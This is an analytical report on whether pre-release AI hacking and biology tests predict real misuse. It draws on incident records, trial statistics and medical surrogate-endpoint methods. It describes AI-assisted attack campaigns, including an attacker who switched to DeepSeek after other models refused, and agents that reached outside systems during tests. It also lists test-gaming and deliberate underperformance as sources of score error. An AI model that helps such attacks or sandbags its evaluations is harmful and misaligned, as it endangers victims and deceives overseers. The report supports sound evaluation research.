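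The agents appeared to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code, but the versions are again unknown. The closest test is probably Wiz and Irregular's, in which agents searched a group of websites with planted flaws and each success cost less than about $10. The real campaign cost five times as much per success, which seems a modest difference given that nobody had planted flaws in its targets. But the models and websites were different, so the figures may be close by chance.

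### How many attempts?

Few accounts of misuse include the number of failures, and those that include it count different things. The campaign below that used the agent framework Hermes comes from CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026). The activist, described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is a French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties and related organisations. The Swiss figures are an official count, reported in The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

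| Case | Counted as a target | Number | Break-ins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes agent with DeepSeek | Scanned system | More than 460 | At least 3 | About 0.7% |
| Open control panel | Website attacked | More than 1,200 | More than 100 | About 8% |
| French-speaking activist | Organisation tracked | 42 | At least 14 | At least 33% |
| Switzerland | Confirmed attack with AI agents | 5 | 4 | 80% |

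A success rate means little unless the investigators define an attempt, and comparing models requires the same definition for each. Scanning a system takes seconds and often leads nowhere, while an attack usually has to get quite far before a government confirms it. The success rates therefore do not show that the Swiss attackers had a model 100 times as capable as the one in the Hermes case.

Incident counts have the same weakness. By mid-November 2026, the public database *AI Hacking Incidents* listed 27 reported attacks from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. Miessler (2026), who made the database, says in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that it has certainly missed some cases and got others wrong. The rise could come from more attacks, more people looking for them, or both. The number of users also grew, so even a real rise in attacks need not mean that each attempt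 had become more likely to succeed.

### Who gets noticed

A developer can see only how its own models are used. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see how the spies used Claude but not what else they used. Attackers can also hide among legitimate customers. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen access keys, so the activity appeared under other people's names.

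Outside researchers often depend on attackers' mistakes to discover misuse. They found the 1,200-site campaign because its owner had left a control panel open, and the Hermes campaign because the agent exposed its own files. In another case, Google's security team found that the tools left easily noticed traces because they favoured speed over stealth (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Careful attackers are therefore probably missing from the record. If they also use models more effectively, the known cases understate what a model can do.

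Better detection can make misuse appear to be getting more dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking over one year. The share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample may differ from the accounts they left out.

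The data hint at which tests matter. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a network, a central part of AISI's simulated attacks. A test that covers only complete attacks would miss the most common kind of help. But the 54 had higher risk scores on average, and the 2025 espionage group stood out for linking many steps together rather than for the number of techniques it used. That supports testing long attacks as well, although the score measures how concerning a case looks to Anthropic and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

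### Safeguards and skilled attackers

A proxy test usually measures what a model can do with its safeguards off. Observed misuse also depends on the safeguards, the price and who has access. Anthropic found hacking misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026, but none of its stronger Fable and Mythos models. A plot of test scores against known misuse would therefore show less misuse of the models that are better at hacking.

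Mythos Preview was the first model to take over AISI's simulated corporate network, so a lack of capability can't explain the gap between the test results and the misuse seen after release. Anthropic attributes the gap to its safeguards. Other possible explanations are limited access to some of the models, the short time since their release, and undetected misuse. The public figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

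Blocking one model can also move the misuse to another. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, notes that Western models had refused the Hermes attacker's offensive tasks. The attacker used DeepSeek partly because of those refusals, so the case is poor evidence that DeepSeek was the most capable choice.

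Many attackers could have succeeded without AI. Anthropic reported in 2026 that none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely new technique, and that the attackers relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. One group included a student who had been an intern at a security company. Anthropic tried to measure uplift in these cases, but it could observe only the attacks with AI, so it had no comparison group. Its claim that such campaigns would until recently have required many skilled people is therefore a judgement, though a plausible one, particularly for the case in which one person attacked dozens of organisations.

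Even the model's role in a known attack can be uncertain. The OECD entry describes the Hermes attacker as using DeepSeek to scan, exploit and compromise systems autonomously. Unit 42, the security team that investigated the case, says the AI searched for targets and started attacks by itself, but that the confirmed impact came from manual exploitation. A researcher who relied on the OECD entry would credit the model with break-ins that a person carried out.

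### The delay before misuse appears

Attackers need time to learn what a new model can do and to build software around it. Anthropic says that the method it first documented in November 2025 had spread by September 2026 to every class of attacker it investigated, partly through freely downloadable software. A count of misuse from a model's first few months would have missed most of that spread.

Publication adds a further delay. The Mexican campaign began in late December, but Gambit first described it on 24 February and published the technical details in April. Some cases in Anthropic's September report were up to nine months old. Developers have usually released a model's successor by the time misuse data exist for the original, so they have to decide on that release without the data.

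### What "no known misuse" means

An invented example shows how little a clean record can mean when attempts are rare. Suppose that a model really could help someone make a biological weapon, that two people a year use it for this, and that the developer has a 10% chance of noticing each case. The chance of noticing nothing all year is

0.9² = 81%.

If the model were useless for making weapons, there would be no such help to notice, and the chance would be 100%. So the developer would probably report "no known misuse" in either situation.

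The same statement would be much stronger evidence about a common crime. With 50 cases a year and the same 10% chance of noticing each one, the developer would miss all of them only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Finding no misuse is informative when the developer expects many attempts and has a good chance of seeing them. For biological weapons, developers don't know how many attempts to expect or how likely they are to notice one.

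A clean public record can also end simply because a company discloses something that had already happened. Anthropic's September 2026 report included biological misuse among its cases. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* described this as the industry's first known admission of its kind. The radio station WDBO more cautiously described blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. On either description, the activity took place while the public record still contained no such cases.

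### Records that could validate a test

Threat reports serve mainly to warn defenders, and they are useful for that. To check whether a test score predicts misuse, researchers would need different information about each case:

1. the exact model version, the agent software and the safeguards in place, so that they can find the matching test score
2. every target the attacker tried, with a definition of a try and the result of each
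3. how far each attempt got and what stopped it
4. which steps people carried out or approved
5. how investigators discovered the case, and who has confirmed it
6. the dates of the model's release, the attack and its discovery

Existing records of misuse lack much of the detail needed for a comparison with pre-release test results. In *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), only 119 of 289 entries name a model, and only 57 have two or more independent publishers. A family name such as "Opus" is often too vague, because it covers versions that got noticeably different distances through AISI's simulated network. The database does include evidence grades, with 146 entries marked as confirmed, and a warning that it counts published reports rather than attacks.

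Adding more databases doesn't necessarily add evidence. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) repeats the 80% to 90% figure from press coverage of Anthropic's announcement, so it is not independent evidence. MIT warns that its incident data come from voluntary reports of uneven quality, which a language model classifies. Databases also need to separate deliberate misuse from testing accidents, because AI agents have reached outside systems during tests, as Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* and others have reported.

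Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Like published discoveries of software flaws, these cases can refute a claim that a model can't do something, but they can't show how often it succeeds. To estimate the success rate, a developer could draw a random sample from all the malicious accounts it finds, record failures as well as successes, and state how many accounts it drew from. The sample would still omit attackers the developer never noticed.

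Developers have good reasons not to publish all of this, because it could identify victims or teach other attackers. They could give the full records to a government institute such as AISI and publish only totals for each model version. The institute could then check whether real attacks stop at the same steps as the model's attempts on a simulated network. If real attackers regularly got past a step where the model fails in tests, either the test is too hard at that step or people are supplying the missing skill. Records of whether the person or the model carried out the step would help to show which explanation is right.

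## Calibrating a cheap score with a few expensive studies

If enough models had both a proxy score and a result on a more realistic criterion, a developer could fit a line relating the two, called the score-to-outcome relation, and use it to estimate a new model's result from its proxy score. The table lists the main comparisons so far and how many models are available for fitting such a line.

| Proxy | Criterion | Models | Direction of the gap | Models with both results |
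|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology exams | Laboratory trial with novices | Mid-2025 models, mixed freely | Proxy overstated ability | 1 pooled result |
| Biology questions, model alone | Same questions, novices with AI | Several, mixed freely | Usually overstated | 1 pooled result |
| Virology questions | Expert-graded protocols | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Unclear | 3 |
| Hacking puzzles | Simulated company network | GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and later models | Similar ranking, but overstated two open-weight models | At least 9 |
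| Puzzles on one website | Same websites, no target given | Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Overstated | 3 |
| CyberGym | New flaws in real software | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | Same ranking | 2 |
| Cybench puzzles | Live university network | GPT-5, Sonnet 4 | Missed a large difference between agents | 2 |
| Hacking challenges, agent alone | Same challenges, people with chatbots | Different models in each | Unclear | 0 |
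| SWE-bench Verified | Developers' working time | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Overstated | 1 pooled result |
| SWE-bench Verified | Maintainers' decisions to merge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5 | Overstated | 5 |
| Hacking tests before release | Observed misuse | Version mostly unknown | Unknown | 0 |

Nine of the eleven rows have three models or fewer. In the pooled rows, which include the question sets from Zhang and colleagues, people used several models, and nobody can separate the models' effects. Hong and colleagues also changed the mix of models during the laboratory trial, adding GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended.

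Some of the other counts are less useful than they look. The three models that Wiz Research and Irregular tested all solved the same nine websites, so there is no difference in their scores to compare with other results. No model took part in both the hacking trial by Aguirre and colleagues and RAND's later retest with agents.

### What an anchor costs

An anchor is one model's result in an anchor study. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, writes in a post for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million. He puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million and that of the LAB-Bench question set at $2.9 million, so a large trial costs about as much as a leading benchmark.

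The comparison understates the trial's relative cost, because anyone can rerun a benchmark on the next model for very little, while the $1.9 million bought a single pooled result. At that price, five anchors would cost $9.5 million and twenty would cost $38 million. Righetti answers that models now beat most biology benchmarks within months. A developer who values a benchmark mainly as proof that models are worse than experts therefore has to keep paying for new ones.

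Righetti considers money a smaller obstacle than staff. The trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year while they designed and piloted the tasks, got ethics approval and recruited 153 participants. Later trials should go faster, but they will still need excellent operations staff, who are hard to find.

Anchors in hacking cost far less when no person takes part. RAND's retest cost less than $20 in model fees. The low cost is probably the main reason the simulated network has the most models in the table, although such results leave out the user.

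### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A *surrogate endpoint* is what a trial measures instead of how patients feel, function or survive, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. Between 17% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024).

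In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate, which textbooks usually give as four:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome.

The fourth is the demanding one. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for judging surrogates, states it in terms of the rate at which patients reach the outcome. In simpler notation it is

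P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the patient's outcome. The equivalent for AI would be that two systems with the same score always do equally well on the criterion. This did not hold on the university network, where the results of two agents with nearly equal puzzle scores differed almost threefold.

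The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known case of a surrogate that misled doctors. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. CAST tested whether suppressing them saved lives. It first gave patients a drug, then randomly assigned only those whose irregular beats the drug had suppressed (1,727 of the first 2,309) to receive either the drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already done well on the surrogate.

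Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) taking them died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. Irregular heartbeats did predict which patients were more likely to die, but that didn't mean a drug that removed the irregular beats would also remove the risk.

A biology score could mislead in the same way. Stronger models tend to score higher and may also help novices more. But a developer could raise a model's score by training it on similar questions, or lower it by removing virology papers from the training data. In either case, the model's usefulness might not change by the amount the old pattern implies.

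Few single trials have the statistical power to verify Prentice's fourth criterion, as *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains. Marc Buyse and colleagues therefore developed a method that uses many trials. Researchers estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true outcome in each trial, then examine how well the first effect predicts the second across trials.

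Another reason AI evaluators need many studies is that Prentice's criterion requires both measurements on the same patient, whereas a benchmark scores a model's output and a trial measures people. Schultzberg (2026), of Spotify, raises this problem in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* for companies that want to release changes to AI products based on test scores. He also proves that the two kinds of validity are independent. A surrogate can satisfy Prentice's criterion within every trial and still be useless for predicting effects across trials, and the reverse can also happen.

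Medicine's record of checking surrogates is patchy. The FDA, the US drug regulator, publishes a table of surrogates that companies may use. According to Emory University, a study led by one of its researchers examined 37 of them for chronic diseases other than cancer. MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals* reports that the study found no meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials, for 59% of those surrogates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* objects that drug developers nevertheless treat everything in the table as accepted. A benchmark that appears in enough AI safety frameworks could come to be accepted in the same way.

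### What five anchors can establish

Suppose that researchers manage to collect five anchors and find a correlation of 0.8 between the proxy score and the criterion. This sounds strong. A standard method for finding the 95% confidence interval, Fisher's transformation, goes as follows:

- transformed correlation: ½ × ln(1.8 / 0.2) = 1.10
- standard error: 1 / √(5 − 3) = 0.71
- interval: 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.71 = −0.29 to 2.48
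- converted back to a correlation: −0.28 to 0.99

The data are compatible with a nearly perfect proxy and with one whose scores are slightly negatively correlated with the anchor results. With twenty anchors and the same correlation, the interval would be 0.55 to 0.92, which at least rules out a useless proxy. With three anchors, calculating the standard error requires dividing by zero, so this method gives no interval for most rows of the table.

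A developer usually wants to predict the result for one new model, which is harder than establishing that a correlation exists. The 95% prediction interval extends on each side of the fitted line by

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − m)² / Σ(xᵢ − m)²).

Here n is the number of anchors, x is the new model's score, m is the anchors' average score and s is the residual standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of the anchors from the line. The multiplier t allows for the small sample and is 3.18 for five anchors. When x equals m, the last term is zero, and with five anchors the interval extends 3.18 × √1.2 = 3.5 residual standard deviations above and below the line.

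Take five invented models that score 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% on an exam, and let s be 5 percentage points of uplift. The margins for a new model are then:

| New model's score | Margin on predicted uplift |
|---|---|
| 40% | ±17 points |
| 60% | ±20 points |
| 70% | ±23 points |
| 80% | ±27 points |

New models often score higher than every anchor, so the last two rows are the ones that matter. Even those rows are based on the assumption that the relation stays linear beyond the data. If novices start to succeed only once a model's advice is nearly free of errors, their success rate could stay flat for years and then rise steeply.

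Knowing the score also helps less than a correlation of 0.8 suggests. Predicting from the five outcomes alone, without the scores, would give a margin of about 3.0 standard deviations of those outcomes. Using the scores reduces the margin by a fifth, to about 2.4, when the new score equals the average of the existing five.

### Errors in the anchors

These calculations treat each anchor as one exact result, but a trial only estimates how much a model helps. In the laboratory trial, the standard error of the difference between the groups was

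√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) = 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. If the true uplift from different models also varied by about that much, half of the variation between trials would be noise.

Anthropic's trials suggest how much repeated measurements of uplift can differ. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI help with harmful tasks, only one of which has public data. Three of the nine include Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its uplift on drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon was 2.1 in the trial published with the model and 1.5 in a later trial, and its uplift on reconstructing a virus was 1.3. A researcher fitting a line would have to choose which of these three values to plot against the model's single benchmark score.

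Noise of this kind makes a good proxy look worse than it is. The *reliability* of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences. Schultzberg shows that the squared correlation in the data tends towards the true one multiplied by the reliability of both measurements. In one example the score has a reliability of 0.8, the outcome 0.5 and the true squared correlation is 0.6, so researchers would see

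0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Subtracting the known noise corrects most of this error when there are a couple of hundred past cases, but five are far too few. Even with hundreds, a score isn't safe to rely on by itself. Schultzberg simulated a rule for releasing product changes without a live test, with the target that at most 5% of releases would be harmful or useless. With 100 past changes to learn from, 20% of the simulated rules missed the target, and with 400 changes, 6% still did.

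Accurate measurement can also reveal that two things are barely related. Schultzberg had a language model rate how informative 183 alternative headlines were and compared the ratings with readers' clicks. Both measurements were fairly reliable, but after correction for noise the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks. This is hardly surprising, since an informative headline isn't necessarily a tempting one. A virology exam may likewise measure something other than whether a novice would succeed.

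### Models from one family

Ten anchors from two developers provide less information than ten from ten developers. Models from one company share much of their training data and methods, so they are likely to depart from the fitted line in the same direction. If a company trains all its models to explain laboratory work patiently, all of them may help novices more than their scores imply.

For estimating an average, statisticians discount related observations with the formula

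effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of models in each family and r is the correlation between their errors. Ten models in two families of five, with r at 0.5, are worth 10 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 3.3 independent ones. Nobody has measured r for danger tests, and the discount for a fitted line also depends on how the scores are spread, so the 3.3 is only a rough guide.

The best-covered pair has this weakness. AISI's April 2026 chart of results on the simulated network covers nine models, five from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. A line fitted to their results might predict Anthropic's next model well. Predicting a third company's model depends on how much companies differ, and two companies provide very little evidence about that. The later open-weight models, which did worse on the network than expected from their puzzle scores, may be an example of such a difference.

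In a related analysis, AISI checked whether its estimate of how fast hacking ability is growing depended on any single model. It left out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This easy check is good for catching one odd result, but it can't detect a peculiarity that several related models share, because the others stay in the data when one is removed. Researchers should therefore also leave out all of one developer's models at a time.

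Mixing different groups of models can create a correlation that exists in none of them. For example, old models might have low scores and give little help, while new models have high scores and give a lot. Even if the score is unrelated to the help within each generation, the combined data will show a strong correlation, which only reflects the difference between old and new models. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the squared correlation is zero within each of two groups but 0.81 in the combined data.

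### Getting more from each study

The most direct remedy is to test several models in one trial, since most of the costs are fixed. But dividing the same participants among more groups makes each result less precise. Splitting 153 people among three models and an internet group would put about 38 in each group, and a 6.6% success rate would mean two or three successes per group. The models also need to differ widely in score. This approach assumes that the differences between models carry over to other people and tasks. And because every model is compared with the same internet group, an unusually high or low result in that group by chance would shift all the uplift estimates in the same direction.

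Measuring *intermediate outcomes* can provide more information from the same participants. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues set a milestone for each task in advance, such as keeping cells healthy through one round of growth rather than all three. If half of the internet group reached a milestone, a trial of that size would have about a two in three chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, compared with 36% for the core tasks as a whole. AISI's simulated network has nine milestones along its 32 steps, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

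This assumes that people or models who get further are more likely to finish, so a milestone is itself a surrogate endpoint and can fail to predict who finishes. In molecular cloning, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last. Hong and colleagues also point out that their milestones came late in each task, so the milestones could not separate people who made good early progress from people who made almost none.

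Researchers can also combine many benchmarks into an estimate of one *shared ability*. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from several benchmark scores at once:

U = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + … + βₙ × benchmark n

With five anchors and five benchmarks, some set of coefficients will nearly always fit every anchor exactly, even if the scores are random numbers. Reducing the benchmarks to a single ability score first avoids this, but it assumes that the same ability drives both the benchmark scores and the laboratory results. Righetti observes that many benchmark scores are highly correlated across fields, which gives the assumption some support. However, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that tests with a similar format sometimes correlate more strongly than tests of a similar concept, so a shared factor might reflect skill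 at multiple-choice questions. A better ability score also doesn't reduce noise in the outcomes. In Schultzberg's example, a perfectly reliable score would raise the observed figure only from 0.24 to 0.30.

Forecasts can fill gaps where no trial exists, if people record them before the results are known. Parry and colleagues scored their forecasters on 12 questions about the laboratory trial, and the best fifth were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. A developer could ask such people what a trial of a new model would find and give more weight to those with better records. This assumes that accuracy on one trial carries over to the next, which a single trial can't establish.

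Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks. After seeing the result and one another's answers, half the forecasters predicted between 6% and 7.5% success for the AI group in a 2026 repeat. Chance could move the result of a 77-person group by more than those 1.5 percentage points. Forecasters can also judge a link that no experiment tests. Most thought success in the trial would correlate strongly with the ability to construct an influenza virus.

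When the bottleneck is grading, researchers can combine *many cheap labels with a few good ones*. Suppose an AI grader approves 30% of 1,000 laboratory plans. Researchers choose 50 at random and have technicians carry them out. The grader had approved 32% of those 50, but only 20% work. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 is

30% − (32% − 20%) = 18%.

The correction is valid only if the 50 are a random sample, and a comparison needs checked plans from both groups. Schultzberg shows that a small difference in the grader's accuracy between groups can reverse a result. If the grader is three percentage points less likely to recognise good work from the AI group, a real improvement of 2 points can appear as a loss of 0.25. Grading more plans without the checks would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error. Even when done well, this method improves the estimate only for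 the models in the study and adds no new anchors.

### Requiring an R² above 0.25

Vaccaro and colleagues require a proxy to have an *out-of-sample R²* above 0.25, meaning that it explains more than a quarter of the variation on similar tasks in new data. To decide which tasks count as similar, experts would rate them on features such as complexity, the tools required and how easily others could detect the activity.

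The best part of the proposal is its requirement to test predictions on new cases. The need for this can be seen in the three agents that have both Cybench scores and results on the university network. A line fitted to all three has an R² of 0.32, which would pass. But a line fitted to only the two GPT-5 agents predicts a score of −117 for the agent that used Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 23.6. Leaving out each agent in turn gives an R² far below zero, meaning that the predictions are worse than guessing the average.

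An R² of 0.25 reduces the typical prediction error by only 13%, to √(1 − 0.25) = 87% of what it would be without the proxy. The paper's appendix sets a lower standard, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target. That is an R² of about 0.06, which reduces the error by only 3%. Anyone who adopts the proposal needs to know which standard applies.

With few anchors, chance often determines whether a proxy near the threshold passes. If researchers had only five models and checked the fit on those same five, a worthless proxy would have about a 20% chance of showing a positive correlation strong enough to pass. With twenty models, the chance would be about 1%. Noise can also make a good proxy fail. In Schultzberg's example, it lowers a true squared correlation of 0.6 to a measured 0.24, which would fall just below the threshold.

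R² may also be the wrong measure for some decisions. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which tests ways of predicting agents' benchmark results from fewer tasks, found that predicted rankings stayed accurate under strict checks while R² fell sharply. A proxy could therefore fail the rule and still identify which of two models is more dangerous. That is enough for deciding which model to put through an expensive trial, but not whether a model's uplift is below some limit.

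Vaccaro and colleagues give a worked example of the step from similar tasks to a dangerous one, in which a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 to its target has an 88% chance of meeting the correlation standard. They chose the coefficients for illustration, and the same coefficients would give a proxy with no similarity a 68% chance. Researchers would have to estimate real coefficients from pairs of tasks they can safely measure, which excludes the threat tasks. The rule is useful for rejecting bad proxies, but passing it is not enough to justify a safety threshold.

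### A trial every six months

Righetti proposes regular trials, perhaps two a year, to validate the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. Trials take too long to run on every model. Developers usually have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running.

The schedule is slow for calibrating benchmarks if each trial pools its models. Collecting five anchors would take five trials, or about two and a half years, and by then the first anchor would describe models that few people still used. Testing three models separately in each trial would be much better. If each new trial kept one model from the previous trial, two trials would cover five models, and the repeated model would show whether a change in participants or tasks had shifted the results. With an internet group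 and about 76 people in each group, every trial would need some 300 participants, twice as many as the first trial, and the extra participants would be expensive even though the extra model may be cheap.

Different organisations could contribute to one series if they used the same tasks. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts towards this, including standard task libraries and evaluation software with fixed versions.

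The series would work better for detecting large increases in novices' success rates. Righetti gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. If 6.6% of novices succeeded without AI, a trial with 76 people per group would have a better than 80% chance of detecting that rise. Before the first trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices would succeed without AI, so such a rise would have been much harder to interpret.

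An alarm every six months is useful only if the developer can still act on it. Righetti therefore limits the proposal to releases that are at least partly reversible, such as a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can tighten safeguards later. The proposal excludes models that anyone can download and cases where the possible harm between trials is unacceptable. It also covers only threats that somebody has turned into a trial, and Righetti wants work to start now on trials with teams of experts.

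Because volunteers may not draw out everything a model can do, Righetti would not let the trials replace other tests. Developers should also build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters that block dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for a worrying result before starting could spend much of the time until the next trial without adequate protection.

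## Why a checked proxy stops predicting for newer models

A calibration comes from studies of particular models, users and targets, so it may predict less accurately when developers apply it to newer models. *Validity decay* is the weakening of the relation between scores and outcomes as models, training, users or targets change.

The simplest relation is a straight line,

outcome = a + b × score + error,

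where a and b come from the fitted data and the error covers everything that the score leaves out. If a new model scores higher and also gives more help, in the proportion that b implies, the calibration still works. It can fail in three ways:

- The score moves and the outcome doesn't, for example because the test questions were in the training data.
- The outcome moves and the score doesn't, for example because attackers build better tools around the same model.
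- The relation itself changes, for example because a new training method raises exam scores more than it raises practical skill.

An evaluator who has only a new model's score can't tell whether any of these has happened, but the main causes tend to push the error in known directions.

| Cause | What changes | Usual error about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Score stops rising while ability grows | Understated |
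| Leaked questions, or training aimed at the test | Score rises | Overstated |
| Training that improves skills unevenly | Relation | Either |
| Agents and better tools | Outcome rises | Understated |
| Users learning to get more from models | Outcome rises | Understated |
| Cheating on the test | Score rises | Overstated |
| Holding back on a recognised test | Score falls | Understated |
| Patched or hardened targets | Outcome falls | Overstated |

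### Saturation

As models improve, they master the easy questions first, so a growing share of a test's questions no longer distinguish one model from another. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that the score can be calculated correctly and still mean less than it used to.

Anthropic once used a set of AI research tasks to rule out danger, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up research much. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but two. Anthropic now reports the results only for comparison with earlier models.

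A proxy can lose most of its value long before every model gets full marks. Suppose that scores correlate 0.8 with the outcome across all models, but the spread of scores among current models is only a quarter as wide. If the line and the typical size of the errors stay the same, the correlation among current models is

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²),

where r is the original correlation and u is the ratio of the two spreads. The figures work out as:

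- top: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2
- bottom: √(1 − 0.64 + 0.64 × 0.0625) = √0.40 = 0.63
- correlation among current models: 0.2 / 0.63 = 0.32

The score now explains only 10% of the variation, down from 64%, even though the underlying relation hasn't changed. The prediction errors are no larger than before, but the differences between models are now small compared with them. Such a proxy could still separate a 2023 model from a 2026 one, but it would be little help in choosing between two 2026 models, which is closer to the decision developers face. Real saturation is often worse, because scores bunch up near the maximum even when abilities don't, so the relation also stops being a straight line.

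Something like this happened with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were level on AISI's expert puzzles but far apart on ExploitGym. Many of the hacking benchmarks first used to compare them were close to saturated, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On an index of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some of the early comparisons were also misleading because they used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5.

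### Leaked questions

The 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so the problems and their solutions can end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 spent 15 turns per problem probing three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task, for some of the problems. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had been trained on.

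The benchmark also had errors that lowered scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set), mostly tests that reject correct code. If nobody could solve those problems fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Because leaks raise scores and bad tests lower them, the total score is a poor measure of ability.

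OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but pass rates on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If 30% are broken, a score of 80.3% must include passes on some broken tasks.

Leaks of test material into a model's training data mostly make a danger test overstate what the model could do in a new situation. But an attacker can still benefit from a model's memory of a published security flaw, because many organisations are slow to update their software.

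### Training that improves skills unevenly

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same overall ability but still differ widely. The general index in the table is Anthropic's own and combines dozens of benchmarks. OSS-Fuzz here means an Anthropic test in which a model searches open-source programs for flaws, without hints, and tries to exploit them.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
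| General index | 162.1 | 161.3 |
| OSS-Fuzz: share of targets with any success | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts ending in a full exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench: long attack scenarios | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity. The model is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. A developer who predicted Opus 5's skill at exploit development from its general ability would have overestimated it.

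For attacks on networks, the exploit tests would have been wrong in the other direction. In AISI's tests, an early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, in 8 of 10 attempts, about as good a result as Mythos 5's. AISI builds its ranges with reused passwords, configuration errors and outdated software, so an agent can probably get through without writing the most difficult exploits.

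Biology provides a similar example. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the Virology Capabilities Test, slightly above Mythos 5's 0.56. Anthropic also gave both models 24 hours and a $10,000 budget for a harmless project, designing 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a closely related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are weak evidence, and both Opus 5 runs used an early version. Still, Anthropic relied partly on this result in judging Opus 5 less capable of developing new weapons. A better prompt or a small update might stop Opus 5 from getting stuck, which would make it more useful without changing its test score.

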